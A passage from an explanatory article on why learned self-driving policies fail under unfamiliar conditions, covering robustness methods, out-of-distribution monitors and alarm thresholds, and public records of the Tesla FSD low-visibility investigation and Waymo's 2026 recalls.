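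The gains have been hard to reproduce outside such small examples. Two of the method's four inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), compared many methods of this kind under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. On average, carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as any of them. One difficulty is choosing λ. Developers who choose it by testing in the new environment are using information they are supposed to lack, but if they test only in the training environments, they may choose a value that leaves the shortcut in place.

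The penalty also stops working when a large network fits every training example exactly. The squared error and each derivative are then zero in every town, so the penalty is zero whether the network relies on the pedestrian or the shops. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a linear model, the method can also fail unless there are more environments than irrelevant dimensions. Two towns may be enough to rule out one misleading color, but a camera image contains many irrelevant details.

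### Pretrained features with missing patches

A pretrained encoder supplies variety from outside the driving data. A network that learned from web pictures has presumably processed many snowy streets, even if the driving recordings contain none. Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026), in *See Less, Drive Better*, combine such features with random removal:

1. The pretrained image-and-text model BLIP-2, whose weights stay fixed, divides each camera image into patches.
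2. A program randomly selects half of the patches and computes features only for those.
3. It fills the other positions with zeros, so the remaining features keep their places in the image.
4. A small policy network computes steering and throttle from the result.

The method removes a new random half of the patches from each image, both in training and on the road. Mallak and colleagues argue that the policy can do without them because the patches' features overlap heavily and each contains some information about the whole scene. They found that 17 of 64 components accounted for 90% of the variation in the features. They expect random removal to keep the policy from relying on particular patches.

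The policies were trained on summer drives along rural roads in dry weather and daylight, then tested in a closed-loop simulator built from about two hours of real driving. The tests covered 14 unfamiliar conditions, including snow, night, city streets and animals on the road. The score is the average share of a 20-second episode that the car completes before it leaves its lane, gets too close to something or points more than 30° away from the lane.

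| Policy | Average in unfamiliar conditions | Snow, with other cars | City, dry day, with other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretrained features | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| BLIP-2 features, all patches | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| BLIP-2 features, random half | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Pretrained features account for most of the gain. Removing patches adds six points on average, but the benefit varies with the details of the method. Keeping 30% of the patches gave about 0.89 and keeping 70% gave about 0.88, while one variant did worse than using all of them.

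Random removal should help least against a cue that covers much of the image. If a pedestrian's head and shoulder fill three patches, all three are missing in about one image in eight, although nearby patches may still contain traces of them. A row of shops that fills 60 patches almost never disappears completely. In the braking example, where the background was already the more reliable cue at home, removing patches could therefore make the model rely on the background more. The tests changed the season, the weather and the road users, but never reversed a link between a background and an action, so they don't show whether this happens.

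Mallak and colleagues also ran the policy on a Lexus without further tuning. It followed a road through a public park, and in a dim underground garage without clear lanes, it steered correctly and avoided cones and boxes. They say they judged real driving by how often the safety driver had to intervene, but they report no intervention counts and did not run the car with the version that uses all patches. The test therefore shows that the policy can work outside the simulator, but not how reliably it works or whether removing patches helped.

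Another form of augmentation in the same study used a language model to list things in the training scenes and plausible substitutes for them, such as a house for a tree. A program then swapped the corresponding features. This added 1.7 points on average in the conditions where the policy was not already close to perfect. A language model can suggest more changes than an engineer has time to devise, but the policy still trains only on the substitutes the model lists.

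### Adjusting the policy during the drive

Test-time adaptation does not require anyone to predict the change, because the policy keeps learning after deployment, without labels. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, use two signals that are available on the road. One is the network's uncertainty about what it has detected. If q is the probability it gives to a detection, the uncertainty is

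−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

This is largest at q = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. The other signal is the squared distance between where the planner expected the car to be by now and where it actually is. At each moment the program works as follows:

1. It calculates how small changes to a few scaling weights would reduce the sum of the two signals, and proposes an update.
2. It limits the update so that the weights stay close to their recent average.
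3. It recomputes the earlier plan with the new weights, and keeps them only if that plan comes closer to the car's actual position.

In UniAD, the method adjusts only 30,208 of about 132 million weights and takes 47 milliseconds per image.

Fang and colleagues trained SparseDrive on the Boston part of nuScenes and tested it on recorded drives in three areas of Singapore. Traffic drives on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore, and the roads, buildings and vehicles also differ.

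| Area | Path error, before | Path error, adapted | Collision rate, before | Collision rate, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

Adaptation helped in all three areas, but path errors remained well above those in Boston. The results don't show how much of the original increase in error came from driving on the other side of the road. Testing the planner on mirrored recordings from Boston would help separate this effect from that of changing cities.

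The improvement may not carry over to a car that drives itself. In a recorded drive, a human driver who knows to keep left determines where the car goes. The planner compares its earlier plan with the car's actual position and so learns, a moment late, part of what the driver did. When the planner controls the car, the position results mainly from its own plan. If it steers into the wrong lane exactly as planned, the second signal is close to zero and doesn't correct the mistake.

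The first signal can also be misleading. If the network gives a half-hidden pedestrian a 40% chance of being a person, the quickest way to reduce the uncertainty is to lower that chance toward zero. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that confidence does not guarantee a correct interpretation, so they combine the two signals. When they added strong noise to the nuScenes images, using only the distance signal with the same safeguards slightly raised UniAD's collision rate, while the combination removed about a third of the increase caused by the noise.

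Small closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive used noisy images instead of a new city. On ten routes, the driving score rose for all five planners, but only two completed more routes. For planners with several adaptation settings, the reported results come from the highest-scoring setting, so they probably overstate the gains somewhat.

### Practicing on the map of a new city

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) presents NOMAD, which adapts a planner to a new city before the car drives there, using a map of the lanes and rough figures such as speed limits and traffic density. A program places simulated cars on the map and gives each a destination. The same policy drives all of them, so it learns by interacting with copies of itself. Each car's reward is 1 for reaching its destination, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the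 road.

With such a simple reward, the cars might develop effective but strange habits. NOMAD therefore starts with a policy π⁰ that has learned from human drivers in the original city, and maximizes

expected reward − λ D(π⁰ ‖ π)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows when the new policy π gives a low probability to actions that were likely under π⁰. Training can still change such a habit, but only if the gain in reward exceeds the penalty.

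Wang and colleagues transferred a driving policy from Boston to Singapore and tested it in nine-second simulated scenes from recorded traffic. The original policy reached its destination in 42% of cases, and the adapted one in over 90%. A score for similarity to human driving in Singapore also rose, from 0.679 to about 0.765. Training used no recordings of Singapore drivers, but calculating the similarity score did, so a developer would still need some local recordings to pick the most human-like version of the policy.

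The policy receives the car's own motion and destination, nearby vehicles, and the edges and lanes of the road, but no camera images. NOMAD therefore shows that a planner can learn a new city's traffic patterns, including which side to drive on, from a map if it is given an accurate description of the scene. It doesn't address whether a camera network trained in Boston can recognize Singapore's lanes and vehicles.

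A developer could use the adapted planner as a teacher for a camera-based student, but the student would need images of Singapore, either from a simulator or from test drives. Collecting images without expert driving is cheaper than recording demonstrations, but someone still has to visit the city. Wang and colleagues also describe work at Wayve in which large pretrained models drove in new cities without local data where traffic resembled the training data. Cities with distinctly different traffic patterns still required demonstrations.

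## Detecting unfamiliar conditions, and the record on public roads

A policy will eventually meet a scene unlike any in its training recordings, however varied they are. A monitor, a program that runs alongside the policy and looks for signs of trouble, can limit the harm if it raises an alarm early enough and the car then responds safely.

### Disagreement among networks

Engineers can train several copies of a policy on the same data from different random starting weights. All the copies learn to match the expert in familiar scenes, but nothing in training makes them agree elsewhere. Suppose five copies approach the half-hidden pedestrian at the junction and output accelerations of −1.8, −1.9, −2.0, −2.1 and −2.2 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.14. At a flooded road, a situation absent from the training data, they might output 0.5, 0, −1, −3 and −4, with a standard deviation of 1.7.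 A monitor that triggers when the standard deviation exceeds 0.5 m/s² would respond only to the flooded road.

Five networks need about five times as much computation as one. They can also disagree in a familiar scene when more than one action is reasonable. For example, if a driver could merge either ahead of a lorry or behind it, some networks may choose one and some the other.

### Distance from the training data

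A monitor can also compare the features of the present image with those of the training images. Some features normally vary much more than others, so a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance d, which takes this into account:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of features for the present image, μ is the average over the training images, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, an image one unit from the average in only the first feature has a distance of 1, while an image one unit from the average in only the second has a distance of 10.

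The result depends on what the encoder keeps. If water never affected the expert's driving in the recordings, the encoder may have learned to discard it, and a flooded lane will then have nearly the same features as a dry one. Similarly, the internal state of the CoinRun agents that Trinh and Nguyen studied did not seem to represent the coin. Festival flags hung over a clear lane may cause the opposite error by putting the image far from anything in training.

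### Calibrated error bounds

Conformal prediction puts a bound on a network's errors without any assumptions about how the network works. For example, engineers set aside 999 recorded scenes, have the network predict where the vehicle ahead will be one second later, and sort the 999 errors by size. The 990th smallest, say 0.6 m, becomes the bound. If the next scene comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 99% chance of being no more than 0.6 m.

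The guarantee holds only on average over all scenes. If fog makes up 0.5% of them, every prediction in fog could exceed the bound without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also no longer holds when the source of the scenes changes, which is when it would be most useful to a driver.

A monitor can detect changed conditions by counting how often prediction errors exceed the bound. One second after each prediction, the car can measure where the other vehicle actually went. If conditions haven't changed, only about one error in 100 should exceed the bound. If the errors were independent, five or more out of 100 would exceed it by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so five would be good evidence of a change. In practice the monitor needs more than five, because errors close together in time tend to have the same cause. And if the network never detects the vehicle ahead, it makes no prediction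 to check.

### Sensor health

Other checks concern the camera itself. A program can look for frozen frames, large areas of pure white, or a smear that stays in the same place while the road moves past. It can also estimate how far the camera can see. In fog, the contrast of an object against its background falls with distance x as

C(x) = C₀ e^(−βx)

where β measures the density of the fog. With β at 0.05 per meter, a vehicle 60 m away retains only 5% of its contrast. Suppose the network needs at least that much to detect it. A car that reacts after one second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs v + v²/10 meters to stop from a speed of v. At 30 m/s it needs 120 m, twice as far as it can see, but at 20 m/s it needs exactly 60 m. An estimate of β can therefore tell the car how much to slow down, as well as whether something is wrong.

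Such checks can detect when information is missing, but not when a scene is unfamiliar. A sharp, well-lit image of something the policy has never learned to handle passes all of them.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Each of these methods produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 minutes of driving are dangerous. The monitor's score follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 in ordinary minutes and 2 in dangerous ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in both.

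| Threshold | Dangers missed | False alarms | Time between false alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 of 100 | 15,850 | 6 minutes | 0.5% |
| 2 | 50 of 100 | 2,273 | 44 minutes | 2% |
| 3 | 84 of 100 | 135 | 12 hours | 11% |

Most alarms are false at every threshold because danger is so rare. If a missed danger costs M and a false alarm costs F, an alarm is worthwhile when the probability p of danger satisfies

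pM > (1 − p)F

If M is about 1,000 times F, the best threshold in this example is 1. But a driver who hears a false alarm every six minutes will soon start to ignore the alarms, which makes the real ones much less useful.

Improving the monitor helps more than changing the threshold. If the score averaged 4 in dangerous minutes, a threshold of 2 would miss only about two dangers, with no more false alarms than before. Engineers can also match the response to the score. Easing off the accelerator does little harm if the alarm is false, so a fairly low score can trigger it, but a full stop on a motorway should require a high one.

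### Why a shortcut may not trigger an alarm

In the earlier example, the policy that relied on the background (shops or a park) was right in 95% of scenes in its training town and 10% in the other town. When a pedestrian steps out beside the other town's park, that policy may still assign 95% probability to not braking.

None of the four methods is likely to help. Five copies trained on the same recordings have probably all learned the same cue, so they agree. Parks and pedestrians are each familiar and only their combination is unusual, so the features may lie close to those from training. The error bound comes from scenes in the training town, and the camera has no fault.

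Training some of the copies on images with altered backgrounds would make their outputs differ from the rest, but engineers would first have to suspect that the background was a problem. A check that doesn't use the policy's features is more widely useful. A time-to-contact check, for example, gives the same result whether the background is a park or a shop.

### What the car does next

The simplest response to unfamiliar conditions is to hand control back to a person, but this takes time. At 30 m/s, a driver who needs three seconds to take over travels 90 m before braking and another 90 m while braking at 5 m/s². In fog that limits the view to 60 m, an alarm triggered by the sight of a stationary vehicle comes much too late, so the alarm has to sound when the car enters the fog.

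The driver also has to stay attentive. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes how people become less vigilant when a car handles routine driving smoothly. Tesla uses a cabin camera to check whether the driver is watching the road, but its owner's manual states that this monitoring doesn't activate in poor lighting or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes.

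A driverless car has no human driver to take over, so it has to be able to stop by itself. Stopping in a traffic lane in fog risks a collision from behind, and pulling onto the shoulder requires the car to see the shoulder. It may be safer to slow down early, while the sensors still work well enough to find a good place to stop.

Another type of sensor may detect what the camera misses. Radar waves pass through fog and dust that scatter visible light. If the camera misses a vehicle in 10% of dusty scenes and the radar misses it in 5%, both miss it in 0.5%, provided their failures are independent. But radar can also produce false alarms, for example from strong reflections off a metal bridge. When the sensors disagree, the car needs a rule for deciding which to follow.

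Developers can also keep the car out of conditions it handles poorly. The roads, speeds, times and weather in which a system may run are called its operational design domain. This limit works even when no monitor would notice the danger, but someone has to know in advance which conditions to exclude.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision and relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021. It then introduced a degradation detector, a program that is supposed to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver.

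The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD in October 2024. It had received reports of four crashes that occurred in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust while FSD was engaged. In one, the Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

On March 18, 2026, the agency moved to an engineering analysis. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes this as the agency's highest level of investigation and often the last step before a recall. The new investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, up from 2,410,002. The agency counts nine crashes among them, including the one that killed the pedestrian.

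NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed in the first phase, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

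Tesla began work on an improved detector on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's analysis, the improved version might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has doubts about both the original detector and the updated one, and is examining six more recent incidents. It also believes that crashes may have gone unreported, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labeling that prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently.

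In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for the quantities that determine the tradeoff in the table above, such as the detector's threshold and its counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed dangers. It also asked what happened to detection when Tesla changed the software to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking. Reducing them is a reasonable aim, but it can make the detector miss many more dangers. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 removes 86% of the false alarms but triples the number of missed dangers.

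Another request concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking at the road, or at a phone, could easily miss a silent yellow message. The agency also wants everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of cameras' limits. The title alone doesn't show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

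Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates glare. NHTSA asks which cars have it and whether it would have improved detection in each crash. More precise readings of the light reaching the sensor could well help with sun glare, but they help much less with dust, which blocks or scatters the light from the vehicle ahead before it arrives.

Tesla's answers are mostly confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) explains that one response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) seeks similar protection for material on eight reported incidents. The July letter set a deadline of August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended this to September 23 for eight of the requests,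 including those about the individual crashes, the driver alerts and the radar document. A Digital Trends timeline with events up to mid-October lists neither a recall over poor visibility nor an end to the investigation.

These crashes do not demonstrate a shortcut, because poor visibility is a loss of information. Suppose that there is a vehicle close ahead 30% of the time on a certain road, and that thick dust produces the same brown image in 90% of cases whether or not a vehicle is there. The probability of a vehicle, given the brown image, is

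(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.3

The image adds no information about whether a vehicle is ahead, so no encoder could detect the vehicle from it. But a 30% chance of a vehicle close ahead is still a strong reason to slow down. A policy might not slow down because it had seen too few dusty roads in training, because it was following its own past speed, or for some other reason. The public documents do not establish which explanation is correct.

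Even less is publicly known about some other crashes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that crossed a highway median and killed a man. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covers three others. In both reports, redactions in the crash data limit what the public can learn, and the headlines don't specify whether Autopilot or FSD, which are different products, was engaged. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure marked by cones and flares and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators have not independently confirmed that FSD was active.

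### Waymo's flooded road

Waymo's cars carry radar and lidar as well as cameras and have no driver to warn. The company filed several recalls in 2026. In a recall of this kind, the company formally reports a safety defect and its remedy, usually new software, and the cars generally stay in service.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. On April 20, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* adds that the floodwater in San Antonio swept the car away.

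The car had recognized the hazard, so this case does not demonstrate a shortcut either. The fault seems to lie in how the system chose its response. Slowing down is sensible near a half-hidden pedestrian because it gives the cameras time to see more, but it reveals very little about the depth of water. A car unsure whether it can get through needs to stop or turn around. The recall report does not explain why the planner continued. The planner might have underestimated the depth, given too little weight to the danger, or learned from many shallow puddles that slowing down is enough.

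Waymo responded the same day by restricting where and when its cars drive, using weather information and changes to its maps. This protects passengers without requiring the cars to judge water better, but it covers only floods that somebody can anticipate from a forecast or a map. NHTSA said in its acknowledgement that the final remedy was still under development.

### Closed lanes and an officer's signal

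Waymo's next recall concerned freeway construction zones and covered 3,871 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six times in April when cars in Phoenix did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

The report attributes the defect to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, not recognizing the construction zone, or both. In the first case, the car detected the closure but wrongly gave priority to another hazard. In the second, it might have learned to rely on some other sign of roadworks, as planners in the simulator did with cones and warning signs, or it might have had too few examples of such closures in training. The Phoenix events fit the second explanation better and are the strongest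 candidates for a shortcut among Waymo's cases, though nothing in the report confirms one.

The new software improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the cars slow down if they might be in a construction zone, so the fix does not show what the cause was either. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered such a zone. The company resumed freeway driving on June 25.

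The problem returned in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that three cars entered construction zones in Burlingame, California, and that another tried to get around a police car that was holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide.

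On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies. One is for the problem with closed lanes, which had caused no collisions or injuries, and Waymo is still working on the remedy. The problem returned after the summer update, which suggests that the update did not teach the cars a general rule about closed lanes. However, the cars may also have made more freeway trips, and the November incidents may have involved new kinds of closure.

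The other recall concerns hand signals. On May 8, a Waymo stopped for an officer directing traffic at an intersection. Passing vehicles then briefly hid the officer from its sensors, and the intersection appeared clear. The car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the fleet for this problem on November 6.

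The car had recognized the signal well enough to stop. It may have lacked either a memory of the instruction or a rule that an instruction still applies when the officer is out of sight. This is the problem of partial observability again, and it would arise even if the car's features contained only relevant information. Alternatively, the planner may have had a record of the officer but given more weight to the empty intersection, which in ordinary driving usually means that a car may go.

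Similar behavior led to an earlier recall. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, or began to, and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had listed 19 illegal passes, at least five of them after Waymo had supposedly fixed the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

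### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. In December 2025, BGR cited the company's figures of 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries. Engadget's report on the construction-zone recall cites company figures of 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. Neither article explains how Waymo calculated the figures.

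A percentage of this kind comes from

reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per mile) / (human crashes per mile)

Waymo's crash rate is fairly easy to measure because the company owns its cars and knows how far they drive. The human rate is harder to estimate because people do not report every minor crash, and it has to come from similar roads. City streets and freeways have different crash rates, so a fleet that rarely uses freeways should be compared with a human rate that mostly excludes them. If the fleet does not drive during floods, the human rate should exclude floods too.

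Even a small number of crashes can be enough to show that a large reduction is unlikely to be due to chance. If Waymo's cars had four serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 50, the reduction would be 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 98%. A badly chosen benchmark could distort the result more than chance, but it would have to overstate the number of human crashes by a factor of more than ten to make an increase look like a 92% reduction.

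The crash rates and the recalls are compatible. None of the autumn incidents in closed lanes caused a collision, so they don't appear in a crash count, although each one put road workers at risk. A fleet can have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers overall and still respond to an officer's signal worse than most human drivers would. The crash rates also reflect everything Waymo uses to keep its cars safe, including the operating limits and the remote staff, so they don't measure how well the learned parts would perform alone.

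The nine Tesla crashes don't allow a similar calculation, because the investigation documents do not give the distance driven with FSD. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. Even with that mileage, the rate would describe FSD together with its drivers, who may have prevented many other crashes by taking over.

### Data that would identify the cause

Crash reports can show what a car did and sometimes what it detected, but they rarely show which features led to the action. To find out, engineers could run the software version from the day of the crash on the recorded sensor data and change one thing at a time, as in the paired tests in simulators.

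| Incident | Change to the recording | Result that would point to a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla in dust or glare | Restore a clear view of the vehicle ahead | The car still doesn't brake until the background or its own past speed changes too |
| Waymo at the flood | Keep the water and change the buildings and roadside | The car stops on one street and drives on in the other |
| Waymo in a closed lane | Keep the closure and remove a sign or parked truck that usually accompanies roadworks | The car no longer treats the lane as closed |
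| Waymo and the officer | Keep the officer in view and change only the background | The car ignores the signal in some surroundings |

Engineers would need to repeat each test on many similar recordings, including drives where nothing went wrong, because a single altered image may contain errors that affect the network. They would also need to search the training data for the suspected cue. If closed lanes and parked trucks nearly always appear together in that data, and removing the truck changes the network's plan, the case for a shortcut is strong. If the data contains almost no closures of that type, the lack of examples is a simpler explanation.

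Only the companies have the networks and the training data. In its July letter, NHTSA requests some of what such an analysis would need. For each crash, it asks for the video, the vehicle's logs, the alerts and drawings of the path that FSD planned around other road users. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train the degradation detector. It does not ask how many were used to train the network that drives the car, or request reruns with an altered scene.
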